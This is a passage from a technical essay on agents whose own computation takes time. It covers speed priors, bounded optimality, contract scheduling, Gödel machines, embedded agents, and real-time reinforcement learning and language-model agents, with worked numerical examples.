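Another approach is to drop the worst-case guarantee. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) describes a universal distribution in which random programs run for $t$ steps and can read earlier data as an extra input. For most data and most positions in it, a procedure running in time polynomial in $t$ can approximately sample what comes next. The procedure may still fail on sequences designed to defeat it.

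### Whose running time counts

A speed prior penalises an environment program for its running time, but it doesn't penalise the agent for the time it spends thinking. In AIS, as in AIXI, the environment waits for each action.

The two kinds of time can differ enormously. A program that checks chess moves and answers them by a simple fixed rule is short and fast, so a speed prior gives it a high weight, but finding the best line of play against it may still require an immense search. Encryption can create the same gap even when the only task is prediction. A fast program can expand a stored 100-bit seed into two primes, multiply them, and print the public key, an encrypted message and then the message itself. The program doesn't have to factor anything because it starts with the primes. A predictor that sees only the output must find the seed or break the encryption before it can predict the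 message.

A speed prior is therefore a belief about the world, and Schmidhuber treats it as one. He postulates that the total probability of everything that can't be computed within time $t$ shrinks at least as fast as $1/t$, reasoning that whatever machine computes our universe probably has limited resources. From this he predicts that the probability that the universe will last $2^n$ times as long as it has so far is at most $2^{-n}$, and that large-scale quantum computing will not work well.

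Without such a machine, the postulate has little to support it. Simulating the air in a room molecule by molecule is extremely slow, but that is no evidence against the molecules, because the air itself moves at its usual speed. A better argument for the penalty is that an agent loses little by ignoring hypotheses it can't run in time to use. But that argument depends on the agent's computer and deadline, and neither appears in the speed prior.

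### Learning as saved search time

Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, count the time the solver spends searching. They consider tasks that come with a checker, such as proving a theorem with proof-checking software. A solver with no time limit eventually succeeds by trying every candidate, so experience can only make it faster, not more accurate. They measure the value of learned information by the time it saves.

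Let $h$ be a sequence of steps that leads to a solution, such as a language model's chain of reasoning. If $h$ has $T(h)$ steps and the model gives it a probability $\nu(h)$, the cost of finding it is

$$\tau(h) = \frac{T(h)}{\nu(h)}$$

This is Levin's formula with the probability in place of $2^{-l}$. Dividing the time by the probability prevents a lucky guess from counting as a speedup. Someone searching for an $n$-bit password could guess the first $k$ bits and try all $2^{n-k}$ possibilities for the rest. This attempt is shorter, but it succeeds with probability only $2^{-k}$, so the ratio of time to probability is $2^n$ for every $k$.

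If training on data $D$ raises the probability of $h$ to $\nu(h \mid D)$, the search becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{\nu(h \mid D)}{\nu(h)} = 2^{I_\nu(h:D)}$$

where $I_\nu(h:D)$ is the number of bits by which the data shorten the model's description of $h$. A hint worth ten bits makes the search 1,024 times faster. Achille and Soatto summarise this as "information is speed".

Schmidhuber had already built a program that works this way. His Optimal Ordered Problem Solver keeps its earlier solutions and can call or edit them in later searches. It first learned to write any number of 1s followed by the same number of 2s, which took about 0.3 days on a personal computer. Within a few more days, it used parts of that solution to find a general method for the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle that takes over a billion moves to solve with 30 disks.

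In this form the claim is correct, though it follows almost directly from the definitions of cost and information. Achille and Soatto then replace the model's probabilities with the universal prior to see how much the best possible learner could gain. They conclude that the logarithm of the speed-up can't exceed $K(q)$, the Kolmogorov complexity of the process $q$ that generates the tasks and their solutions, so there would be little to learn in a simple world.

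That conclusion fails when a short program is slow. Suppose every task has the same 300-bit solution, which a 50-bit program computes in $2^{200}$ steps, and there is no better shortcut. Without data, Levin search needs about $2^{250}$ steps to find the solution through this program, fewer than the $2^{300}$ needed to guess it directly. After seeing one solved task, the solver can copy the answer, which makes it faster by a factor of nearly $2^{250}$. But $K(q)$ is only about 50 bits, so the conclusion would limit the speedup to a factor of about $2^{50}$.

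The missing factor of $2^{200}$ is the running time of the 50-bit program. Achille and Soatto's theorem about search time gives the searching machine an oracle for the probabilities $\nu$, so it doesn't count the work of calculating them. That work is small for a language model, which uses a limited amount of computing per step, but for the universal prior it includes running slow programs. Without an oracle, a limit of $l + \log_2 t$ holds for any program that computes the solution from scratch, where $l$ is the program's length in bits and $t$ is its running time. Here the limit is 250 bits. The same quantity limits the errors of the $S_{Kt}$ predictor.

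Achille and Soatto also claim that a system learns only if it is penalized for time, since a solver with no penalty for computation can search by brute force and never needs experience. They restrict this claim to tasks with a checker. The restriction matters because AIXI, which has no penalty for computation, still has to learn a combination lock's code by trying codes.

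## Optimality for an agent whose own thinking takes time

Under a speed prior, an agent can still think for any length of time without penalty. The same is true in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, which compares policies cycle by cycle. To penalize thinking time, a definition of optimality has to rank programs running on a particular machine.

Russell and Subramanian proposed such a definition, called bounded optimality, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), five years before Hutter described AIXI.

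### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian's agents also take turns with their environment, but each turn is one tick of a clock. At every tick, the environment sends a percept and the machine $M$ carries out as many of the program's instructions as it has time for. Until the program reaches a decision, the machine outputs a null action at each tick, and the environment moves on while the program continues its calculation.

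Let $\mathcal{L}_M$ be the set of all programs that can run on $M$, and let $p(E)$ be the probability of facing environment $E$. Running program $l$ on $M$ in $E$ produces a history of the environment's states, and the designer's utility function $U$ gives that history a number. The value of a program and the bounded-optimal program are then

$$V(l,M,\mathbf{E}) = \sum_{E} p(E)\,U(\text{history of } l \text{ on } M \text{ in } E), \qquad l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l,M,\mathbf{E})$$

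If the utility is the reward collected in $B$ seconds, this is the quantity $G_B$ from earlier, averaged over environments.

A perfectly rational agent would maximise the same value over all functions from percept histories to actions. But many of these functions are not feasible, meaning that no program on $M$ can produce each action when it is due. Computability is a much weaker requirement, because a program only has to produce the right output eventually. Russell and Subramanian use chess under tournament rules as an example. A program that searches every line to the end of the game would find the best move, but it might take $10^{50}$ times too long. It also ignores an important percept, the fall of the flag on its clock, which means it has lost.

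On a computer with 8 megabytes of program memory, there are about $2^{67{,}000{,}000}$ possible programs. At least one of them has the highest expected score against a given set of opponents, because a finite list always has a best member. This doesn't conflict with Hutter's suspicion that no program within a time limit can match all the others within the same limit. He wanted a program that does at least as well as every other after every history, while bounded optimality only requires the highest average score.

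### Sorting letters against a deadline

Nobody knows the bounded-optimal chess program, so Russell and Subramanian prove their results for a simpler task. A machine scans the address on a letter and must send it to the right bin before the next letter arrives. When a signal announces the next letter, the machine acts on its best answer so far, or puts the current letter in a reject bin if it has no answer.

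The machine has a set of decision procedures, such as neural networks of different sizes. Procedure $i$ takes $t_i$ seconds, and its recommendation has an expected reward of $q_i$. A program is a fixed sequence of these procedures. If the deadline is known, the best program is the single procedure with the highest $q_i$ that finishes in time. If there is no deadline but every second reduces the reward by $c$, the best program is the procedure with the highest $q_i - c\,t_i$.

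When the deadline is uncertain, it can help to run several procedures in order of increasing quality. Suppose three procedures have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the first ten seconds, and having no answer scores zero.

| Program | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| 2-second procedure alone | 0.16 |
| 5-second procedure alone | 0.25 |
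| 7-second procedure alone | 0.21 |
| 2-second procedure, then 5-second procedure | 0.25 |

The sequence earns 0.2 if the deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds, and 0.5 if it falls later, so its expected reward is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. The expected reward gained from having an early answer equals the expected reward lost by delaying the better one. If the quick procedure took one second instead of two, the sequence would earn 0.30 and beat every procedure run alone. The procedure that makes the best decisions, with a quality of 0.7, is too slow to be the best choice in either case.

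Russell and Subramanian also simulated a sorter with 40 networks that took between 1 and 40 seconds to run, with letters arriving at random. The best sequence of networks and the best single network both peaked at about six letters a minute. At that rate, the sequence did about 7% better on the same hardware. Its advantage grew when the gaps between letters varied more. The simulation assumed a formula for how accuracy rises with running time, so the 7% may not hold for real sorters.

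Finding the best sequence takes little computation in this case. At least one best sequence always has its procedures in order of quality, which leaves about $2^{40}$, or a trillion, candidates for 40 networks. A method that builds up good sequences step by step needs only on the order of 1.3 million operations. But somebody has to supply the networks, their running times and qualities, and the probabilities of different deadlines. Russell and Subramanian show that a learning algorithm can find procedures and estimate their qualities with only a small loss of value. That algorithm runs outside the agent, so it uses none of the agent's time.

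### A constant factor of extra speed

A slightly faster chip can change which program is bounded-optimal, which makes general results hard to prove. Computer scientists face the same difficulty when they compare ordinary algorithms, and they deal with it by ignoring constant factors in running time. Russell and Subramanian do something similar. They call a program $l$ asymptotically bounded-optimal on $M$ if there are constants $k$ and $n_0$ such that, for every rival program $l'$ and every $n > n_0$,

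$$V^*(l,\,kM,\,n) \;\ge\; V^*(l',\,M,\,n)$$

Here $V^*$ is the program's lowest value across all environments of complexity $n$, and $kM$ is the machine $M$ made $k$ times faster. Given a faster computer, the program matches its best rival in the worst case, once the environments are complex enough.

The definition uses a machine $k$ times as fast instead of giving the program $k$ times as long, because a program that controls when it acts has no fixed running time to multiply. Giving it more time also wouldn't move the deadline. For ordinary problems, where the program only has to output a correct answer and an earlier answer is worth more, the definition agrees with the usual one. For example, a sorting algorithm is asymptotically bounded-optimal exactly when its worst-case running time is within a constant factor of the best possible.

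Russell and Subramanian would be happy with such a program "unless $k$ were enormous", but the definition sets no limit on $k$. A constant factor can be very large, as AIXItl's factor of $2^l$ shows.

### Doubling when the deadline is unknown

For uncertain deadlines, the factor can be as small as 4. The method is for contract algorithms, which must be given their running time in advance and can return nonsense if stopped early. You run the algorithm for 1 second, start again with 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on. When interrupted, you use the result of the longest finished run. Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein published the method in 1991, and *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (2024) gives a short account.

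The run of length $2^i$ finishes at time

$$1 + 2 + 4 + \cdots + 2^i = 2^{i+1} - 1$$

and it remains the longest finished run until the next one ends at $2^{i+2} - 1$. If the interruption comes at a time $T$ between these two, $T$ is less than $4 \cdot 2^i$, so the finished run lasted more than $T/4$. For example, after 62 seconds the 32-second run still needs another second. The longest finished run lasted 16 seconds, just over a quarter of 62.

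*Contract Scheduling With Predictions* (2020) interprets the factor of 4 as a processor speed. A computer that is four times faster and uses this schedule does as well as the original computer would if the time of the interruption were known in advance. The guarantee applies only to interruptions after the first run has finished. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) points out that no schedule can guarantee any fixed fraction if the interruption may come arbitrarily early.

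Multiplying the length by some other number $b$ each time gives a factor of $b^2/(b-1)$, which is 4.5 for both $b = 1.5$ and $b = 3$. No other schedule does better than 4 either, according to *Interruptible Algorithms for Multiproblem Solving* (2018), and there is a short proof for runs of increasing length. Let run $i$ finish at time $T_i$, and suppose that a schedule guarantees a finished run of at least $1/r$ of the elapsed time. Just before $T_{i+1}$, the longest finished run is run $i$, which lasted $T_i - T_{i-1}$. So

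$$T_{i+1} \le r\,(T_i - T_{i-1}), \qquad\text{or}\qquad g_i \le r\Big(1 - \frac{1}{g_{i-1}}\Big) \quad\text{with } g_i = \frac{T_{i+1}}{T_i}$$

The difference between $g$ and $r(1 - 1/g)$ is $(g^2 - rg + r)/g$. If $r$ is less than 4, this is positive for every positive $g$, so the ratios $g_i$ keep falling by at least some fixed amount until one drops below 1, which is impossible because a later run can't finish before an earlier one. If $r$ is exactly 4, the numerator is $(g-2)^2$, which is zero at $g = 2$, so the ratio can stay at 2 forever, as it does in the doubling schedule.

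Russell and Subramanian use the schedule to build a single program that is asymptotically bounded-optimal for every distribution of deadlines. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then for 4, and so on. With the three procedures in the table, it runs nothing at first, then the 2-second procedure twice, then the 7-second one. On a machine four times faster, it has the 0.2 answer after half a second and the 0.7 answer after 2.75 seconds. Its expected reward is about 0.55, compared with 0.25 for the best program on the original machine. A program designed for both the faster machine and this particular deadline would get about 0.58, so not knowing the deadline lowers the expected reward by only about 0.03 here.

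The universal program still has to determine when to stop, which an announced deadline settles. If each second of delay instead reduces the value of acting, the right time to stop depends on the size of that reduction, and Russell and Subramanian have to give the program a target quality at which to act. The method also assumes that the question doesn't change during the runs. The address on an envelope, for example, stays the same, so an answer from a run that started earlier is still useful.

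### Who decides how long to think?

An agent might instead work out how much thought to give each decision. In 1971, the statistician I. J. Good defined "type II rationality" as maximising expected utility after taking into account the time and other resources that deliberation uses. A chess program that met this standard would examine exactly the positions that lead it to the best move it can find within its time limit.

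But working out which positions are worth examining also takes time, and it is often harder than the original problem. If the agent counts this time too, it has to decide how long to spend deciding what to examine, and then how long to spend on that decision. In the earlier invented example, a simple formula gave the ideal thinking time of 1.15 seconds, but an agent that needed a minute to derive the formula before each decision would have done better to guess.

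Real chess programs cut the regress short with rough rules, such as a limit on how many moves they look ahead. Type II rationality can't justify such a rule, since some other choice of positions would usually have been better. Bounded optimality can, because it applies to the whole program, including any rules the program uses to control its own thinking. The agent has to run a program that does well on average, but it doesn't have to prove that it is using its thinking time well.

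This moves the optimisation to the designer, who chooses the program before the agent starts and whose time the definition doesn't count. If the designer has a finite list of environments that a computer can simulate, and the task ends after a fixed number of ticks, exhaustive search can find the best program without an oracle. A program that never reaches a decision outputs null actions until the task ends and gets a low score, so the designer doesn't have to find out whether it would ever have stopped.

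But for the chess computer with 8 megabytes, the number of programs to test has about 20 million digits. The mail sorter avoids this only because its designer arranges a few ready-made procedures instead of searching all possible programs. Russell and Subramanian accept that strict bounded optimality is probably difficult to achieve for larger sets of programs.

### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) describes a program meant to take over the designer's search. It can rewrite all of its own code, but does so only after proving that the change is worthwhile. The machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how mathematical formulas can refer to themselves.

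The initial software consists of a policy for dealing with the environment and a program that searches for proofs. The hardware carries out one elementary operation per time step, and the environment can change at the same time. The usual goal is to maximise the expected reward over the rest of the machine's life, which ends at time $T$:

$$u = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{\tau = \text{now}}^{T} r(\tau)\Big]$$

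The formula has no separate penalty for thinking and doesn't need one, because $u$ already accounts for the rewards the machine could have earned in the time it spends searching for proofs.

The search begins with axioms that describe the hardware, the initial software, the rewards and whatever is known about the environment. Its aim is to find a new program together with a proof that

$$u(\text{switch to the new program at time } t_1) \;>\; u(\text{don't switch at time } t_1)$$

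The time $t_1$ is slightly in the future, because checking the proof and preparing the switch also take time. The machine switches only if it can finish both before $t_1$. The new program may then overwrite everything, including the part that searches for proofs.

If the Gödel machine doesn't switch, it continues its search and may find something better later. The value of not switching includes those later opportunities, so the proof shows that switching now is better than waiting for any of them. Schmidhuber calls the change "globally optimal" for this reason. However, the comparison covers only what this search would have found from these axioms. A much better program might fit on the same machine without the search ever finding a proof that it is better. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a Gödel machine is, or ever becomes, bounded-optimal.

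Schmidhuber illustrates the method with a machine that wants to avoid hunger. It is 8 p.m., the fridge is empty, and the shops close at 8.30. The machine has no time to plan the perfect route, but it may find a quick proof that setting off now is better than staying at home, and it can plan the details on the way. (If the proof took 31 minutes, it would go hungry.)

His example with AIXItl concerns a much longer delay. Suppose AIXItl is the initial policy, and the machine could earn rewards by repeatedly pressing a lever. AIXItl would first begin its enormous set-up phase, which earns nothing. Given suitable axioms, there is a short proof that abandoning the set-up and pressing the lever is better. AIXItl cannot reach this conclusion because its set-up procedure is fixed.

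Schmidhuber writes that his machine collapses all levels of thinking about thinking into one, because a proof about one rewrite also covers every later rewrite that follows from it. This deals with the regress for rewrites, but not for the initial search, which starts without any proof that it is worth the time. The designer decides how to divide time between searching and acting, though the machine can change this division later if it proves that doing so would help.

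A Gödel machine's initial search is a form of Levin search over programs that write proofs, and it has the same enormous constant factor. Schmidhuber objects to such constants in Hutter's methods and argues that a Gödel machine could rewrite its search to remove them. This is possible in principle, but the original search would have to find the first such rewrite.

The machine needs no oracle, but it is limited by what it can prove. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine will miss some good rewrites. Schmidhuber acknowledges that, for some environments and utility functions, it can never prove that any rewrite is useful. It would then keep its initial policy and continue searching for as long as it runs. The proofs are also only as reliable as the axioms, so somebody has to supply a correct description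 of the hardware and the environment before the machine starts.

### Agents that the environment computes

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) begin by combining bounded optimality with the universal prior. They allow every policy program that stays within a fixed number of computing steps per cycle and a fixed number of bits for its code and memory. In each cycle, the program outputs an action and the program to use next, which may be a modified version of itself. If it runs out of time, default values replace these outputs. The optimal agent is the allowed program with the highest expected utility under the universal prior, so, unlike AIXItl, it stays within the limits itself.

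In a footnote, Orseau and Ring remark that their definition is uncomputable although the agent it defines is computable. The lookup tables from earlier help to explain why. If the agent's lifetime is $m$ cycles and the limits on memory and time are generous enough, one permitted program is a complete table of AIXI's actions for those cycles, and no program has a higher expected utility. A general method for finding the optimal agent within any given limits would therefore also compute AIXI, which no method can do.

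A designer with a halting oracle could estimate the value of each permitted program as precisely as necessary and pick one that is nearly the best. Only the designer needs the oracle, not the agent, and the designer could do without it by replacing the universal prior with a computable model of the world.

In this definition, the agent's computer is still outside the environment, where nothing can damage it or slow it down. Orseau and Ring's next version stores the agent's code and memory in the environment, which can read and change them, so the agent can die. But "an infinite computational device (or oracle)" still works out what the agent does and delivers the result immediately, so the agent's thinking again takes no time.

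In their final version, the environment also does the agent's computing. There are no longer any separate actions and percepts. Instead, $\pi_t$ is the state, at step $t$, of the part of the world that contains the agent, and $\rho$ gives the probability of each possible next state. With $u$ for utility and $\gamma_t$ for the weight of step $t$, the value of a sequence of states is

$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\,\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\,\big]$$

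The only choice in the formula is the initial state $\pi_1$, which may have at most a fixed number of bits. There is no maximum over actions, because the laws of the environment determine everything after the first step. There is also no separate limit on computing time, so how much the agent can compute depends on what the environment allows. The agent may be able to improve its own hardware.

Orseau and Ring give an example based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either live or dead. At each step, a rule determines every cell's next state from its current state and those of its eight neighbours. The agent starts as a square of cells, and one pattern within it is its "heart". The agent receives a utility of 1 for every step in which the heart survives. Small moving patterns called gliders may arrive from outside and destroy the heart. Detecting and avoiding a glider takes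 a number of steps, during which the glider keeps moving, so an agent that reacts too slowly loses its heart.

A square of 10 by 10 cells has $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible starting patterns. If the designer knew what surrounded the square, a computer could simulate each pattern for a fixed number of steps and pick the best. The search would take far too long even for an agent this small, but it wouldn't need an oracle. If $\rho$ is a universal distribution, the designer again faces the problem from the footnote.

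Orseau and Ring observe that the only genuine choice belongs to the programmers who write the initial program, and that these programmers are part of the environment. Yet the definition selects the best initial program from outside the world, as if the selection took no time. Real programmers have to search while the world changes, and they may have to settle for the best program they can find in the time available. The definition also needs a value for $\rho$, and Orseau and Ring admit that "we greatly lack insight" into it. Leuenberger's *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2017) builds on their formula and concludes that efficient approximations of such models would require a new direction of research.

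### Agents in a world bigger than themselves

Orseau and Ring limit only the length of the agent's initial program. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) examines the consequences of an agent always being a finite part of its environment. It starts from the big-world hypothesis that the world is too large and complex for any agent in it to learn one final solution. An agent should therefore keep adapting and use its limited capacity for whatever matters at the moment. Researchers usually study this by limiting the agent's memory or computing power, but in this paper the limit follows from the agent's place in the world.

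The paper's main construction uses environments like the Game of Life. They can simulate any computer, and each cell depends only on its neighbours. In the Game of Life, an influence travels at most one cell per step, so what the agent's cells do during the next 50 steps can't depend on anything more than 50 cells away. The cells around the agent keep changing while it computes.

An agent made of 100 cells has at most $2^{100}$ internal states, so some ways of responding to inputs are too complicated for it. A larger agent can do more, but the environment always has room for even more complicated behaviour.

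Lewandowski and colleagues don't judge the agent by reward. They propose a quantity called interactivity, where $K$ is Kolmogorov complexity and an agent's behaviour consists of its inputs and outputs:

$$\text{interactivity} = K(\text{future behaviour}) - K(\text{future behaviour} \mid \text{past behaviour})$$

If describing an agent's future behaviour takes 1,000 bits without knowing its past but only 200 bits with it, the agent's interactivity is 800 bits. An agent that repeats a single action forever scores close to zero because its behaviour is simple. One that acts on coin flips also scores close to zero, because its past doesn't help predict its future. The paper proves that an agent's capacity limits its interactivity. It also proves that, for a version of the measure based on prediction errors, an agent that stops learning is no longer optimal.

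No algorithm can calculate interactivity in general, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. It can be calculated for finite agents by going through all possible programs, but Lewandowski and colleagues point out that this takes more computing resources than the agent has. The agent therefore can't use this search to find out exactly how well it is doing. As a substitute, their learning algorithm compares the errors of a predictor that has stopped learning with those of one that continues, and looks for behaviour that makes the difference large.

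In the experiments, the agent observed only its own actions. Deep networks with only linear operations maintained their interactivity, and adding layers increased it considerably. Networks with ReLU, a common nonlinear operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, failed to maintain it.

In these experiments, the agent lost nothing by taking time to think. Its next observation was its own next action, so nothing could happen while the network was still planning. The theory places the agent in a world that keeps changing, but the limit it sets on the agent's interactivity depends on how much the agent can store. An agent that reacts after ten steps has the same limit as one that needs a thousand if both consist of the same number of cells.

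## Agents in environments that do not wait

Traffic keeps moving while a driver decides what to do, so the driver always acts on slightly outdated information. The standard reinforcement learning framework leaves out this delay, as does AIXI's. Researchers who included it have found that a slow agent can lose most of its reward, and they have tried several ways to reduce the loss.

### Acting one step late

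Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, give the agent exactly one time step to choose an action. In the usual framework, an action takes effect in the state in which the agent chose it. In theirs, the environment moves on during the choice, and the action takes effect in the next state. If $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the action in force at that step, then

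$$\Pr(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) = p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\;\pi(a_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The first factor is the environment's move and the second is the agent's. The agent has to choose $a_{t+1}$ without seeing $s_{t+1}$. It also needs to know $a_t$, because that action is still changing the state in which $a_{t+1}$ will take effect. A driver who is already turning the wheel to the left, for example, should allow for that when deciding what to do next.

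Ramstedt and Pal prove that their real-time framework, in which each action takes effect one step late, is equivalent to ordinary turn-taking in a modified environment whose state includes the pending action. AIXI therefore already covers fixed delays. Its list of environments includes programs that hold each action back for one cycle, and it can learn that it is in one of them. Turn-taking environments can also be translated into the real-time framework. Chess, for example, fits if the players and the board get alternate time steps.

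But every agent in this framework has the same delay, however long it computes. A program that needs more than one step has to split its calculation into stages, and one that finishes early has to wait for the next observation. AIXI would still need an oracle that answered within one step.

Ramstedt and Pal also tested Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm for controlling simulated robots, with and without the one-step delay. It got less reward with the delay, and they think this is partly because it had to learn from experience that its latest action has no effect until the next step. Their own algorithm has this fact built in. It did better than Soft Actor-Critic under the delay, and in four of six environments it also beat Soft Actor-Critic running without the delay. This doesn't show that delay is harmless, because the new algorithm also merges two neural networks into one, and Ramstedt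 and Pal suspect that this explains the lead.

### What delay costs the best possible agent

Some of the loss is unavoidable, as an invented example shows. A lamp is red or green and changes colour with probability $q$ in each time step. The agent looks at the lamp and names a colour. It gets a reward of 1 if the lamp is that colour when the answer takes effect, and 0 otherwise.

If the lamp waits for the answer, the agent earns 1 every time. If the answer takes effect $d$ steps later and $q$ is below one half, the best the agent can do is name the colour it saw. It will be right if the lamp has changed an even number of times since then, which has the probability

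$$\frac{1 + (1-2q)^d}{2}$$

| Delay in steps | Best reward if the lamp changes 10% of the time | Best reward if it changes 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.990 |
| 2 | 0.820 | 0.980 |
| 5 | 0.664 | 0.952 |
| 10 | 0.554 | 0.909 |
| 20 | 0.506 | 0.834 |

More data or a better algorithm can't improve these numbers, because the agent already knows everything about the lamp except how future chance events will turn out. AIXI would also earn at most 0.9 with a 10% lamp and a delay of one step.

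The loss occurs only when the environment changes unpredictably. If the lamp changed colour at every step, an agent could count the steps and lose nothing, however long the delay.

Suppose a careful look at the lamp takes five steps and is always right, while a quick glance takes one step and is wrong 15% of the time. With the 10% lamp, an agent that acts on its latest glance earns 0.78, and one that acts on careful looks earns at most 0.66. With the 1% lamp, the agent that glances earns 0.84, and the one that looks carefully can earn 0.95. Which method is better depends on how fast the lamp changes.

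### An approximation of AIXI that finishes

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) presented the first approximation of AIXI that could run on ordinary hardware. The program replaces each half of AIXI's formula with a calculation that a computer can finish. Leike and Hutter cite this program, published in a journal in 2011, as an application of AIXI.

The program predicts using a method called context tree weighting. It writes its history as a string of bits and predicts the next bit from the most recent ones, between 32 and 96 of them in the tests. Some rules for predicting the next bit use only the last bit or two, while others use many more. The method averages over all such rules up to the maximum length, giving more weight to simpler ones, and this average replaces the universal prior. The time needed to process a new percept doesn't grow with the length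 of the history.

The agent plans with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples a limited number of possible futures from the model, mostly following the actions that look best so far. As the number of sampled futures grows, the estimated values approach those of expectimax, which examines every possible future.

Veness and colleagues tested the program on nine small problems and, for eight of them, reported what it needed to come close to the best possible score:

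| Problem | Cycles of experience | Simulated futures per action | Search time per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with four cells in a row | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 s |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 s |
| Tiger (listen, then pick a door) | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 s |
| Extended Tiger (stand up first) | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 s |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 s |
| Tic-tac-toe against a random player | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 s |
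| Rock-paper-scissors against a biased player | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 s |
| Kuhn poker (three cards) | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 s |

The amount of data the agent needs here has little relation to the amount of computation it needs. Kuhn poker took 200 times as much experience as Tiger, but only about a hundredth of the search time per action. In Tiger, gold is behind one door and a tiger behind the other. Each time the agent listens, it receives a reward of −1 and hears the right answer with probability 0.85. Opening the wrong door gives a reward of −100. The rules are simple, but the agent has to plan when to stop listening.

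Looking several moves ahead made little difference in most of these problems. When Veness and colleagues replaced the tree search with a simpler method that compares only first actions and simulates later ones at random, the scores barely changed in seven of the eight problems. But in Extended Tiger, the average reward per cycle fell from 3.97 to −0.97.

The ninth problem was a version of the arcade game Pacman in which the agent sees only its immediate surroundings. The agent's score rose with more experience and with more search. It learned to look for food and run away from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. The ghosts in this version move only when Pacman does. In the arcade game, they keep moving while the player waits, so they would have caught Pacman while the agent was still running simulations.

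The program lacks much of AIXI's theoretical appeal. It can't learn patterns that depend on more of the past than its trees cover, and Veness and colleagues don't expect it to handle real images or sound. AIXI also works out when exploring is worthwhile, but doing this properly takes too much computation. The program therefore began each learning phase by choosing at least 90% of its actions at random. Random actions are an inefficient way to get information, and they account for part of the experience in the table.

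Its search can be interrupted, which matters under time pressure. The program keeps a running estimate of each action's value, so it can stop at any moment and take the action that looks best so far. AIXItl can't do this, because it has to run all its programs before it can compare the values they output. But an interruptible search still plans from the situation in which it started, so the action it chooses may be wrong if that situation has changed.

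### Overlapping computations

In *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024) distinguish three reasons why an agent in an environment that keeps changing while it computes gets less reward than a perfectly informed agent that acts at every step. The agent may still be learning. It may have no action ready, so a default behaviour takes over, such as pressing no button. Or its action may arrive too late to fit the situation.

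Let $M$ be the length of an environment step in seconds, $C$ the time the agent takes to compute an action, and $I$ the time between one of its actions and the next. In the worst case, the losses over $\tau$ seconds grow in proportion to the following quantities (for learning and delay, these are lower limits):

$$\text{learning: } \sqrt{\frac{\tau}{I}} \qquad \text{inaction: } \frac{\tau}{I}\cdot\frac{I-M}{M} \qquad \text{delay: } \frac{\tau}{I}\,\big(1-p^{\lceil C/M\rceil}\big)$$

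Here $p$ measures how predictable the environment is. It is the probability of the most likely next state, for the state and action where that probability is lowest. So $p$ is 1 if nothing happens by chance, and 0.9 for the lamp that changes 10% of the time.

Because of the square root, the average loss from learning can shrink towards zero over time, while the other two losses continue at the same rate for as long as the agent runs. The theorems about how well AIXI learns cover only the loss from learning.

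A Game Boy shows about 60 frames per second. If a neural network needs half a second to choose a button and makes only one choice at a time, it acts in one frame out of 30, and a default action is used in the other 29. A larger network may choose better buttons, but it acts less often because each choice takes longer.

Riemer and colleagues deal with this by running many copies of the network at once, with staggered starts. In the example, 30 copies that start one frame apart deliver an action in every frame. This removes the inaction, but each action is still based on what was on the screen half a second earlier.

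If the careful agent starts a new look at the 10% lamp only after finishing the last one, and repeats its old answer in the meantime, its information is between five and nine steps old and it earns 0.61 on average. Five overlapping copies would keep the information exactly five steps old and earn 0.66. No number of copies would reach the 0.9 possible with a one-step delay.

The experiments used real-time versions of Game Boy and Atari games, with networks of one million to one billion parameters. In Tetris, where pieces fall without waiting for the player, networks that computed one action at a time did no better than random play, even with only a million parameters. Running overlapping copies of a network earned much more reward, even for the largest networks. In Pokémon Blue, where players can take their time, overlapping inference and learning let a 100-million-parameter network complete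 the game's battles faster.

How much delay an agent could tolerate depended on how predictable the game was, as one would expect from the formula. In the Atari game Krull, which is predictable, agents beat the human score despite considerable delay. Large networks had trouble staying at a human level in Boxing, where the opponent behaves erratically.

In a preliminary check, Riemer and colleagues gave a network of one million parameters the same delay as the larger networks, and it performed about equally well. The extra parameters therefore seem to have brought little benefit in these games, and the overlapping copies mostly recovered performance that had been lost because of the networks' size.

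The method also needs a lot of hardware. The number of copies has to grow in proportion to the computing time per action, and each copy had its own processor core. If the copies shared one processor, each would run more slowly, which would remove some or all of the advantage.

### Language models at four speeds

Current language models can often improve an answer by writing out long reasoning first, but this takes time. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) measures the effect of this delay in three simple games: crossing a busy road, steering a snake towards food that soon disappears, and cooking soup with a partner. The game moves on after the model has had time to write a fixed number of tokens (word fragments), and it uses a default action if the agent doesn't have one ready.

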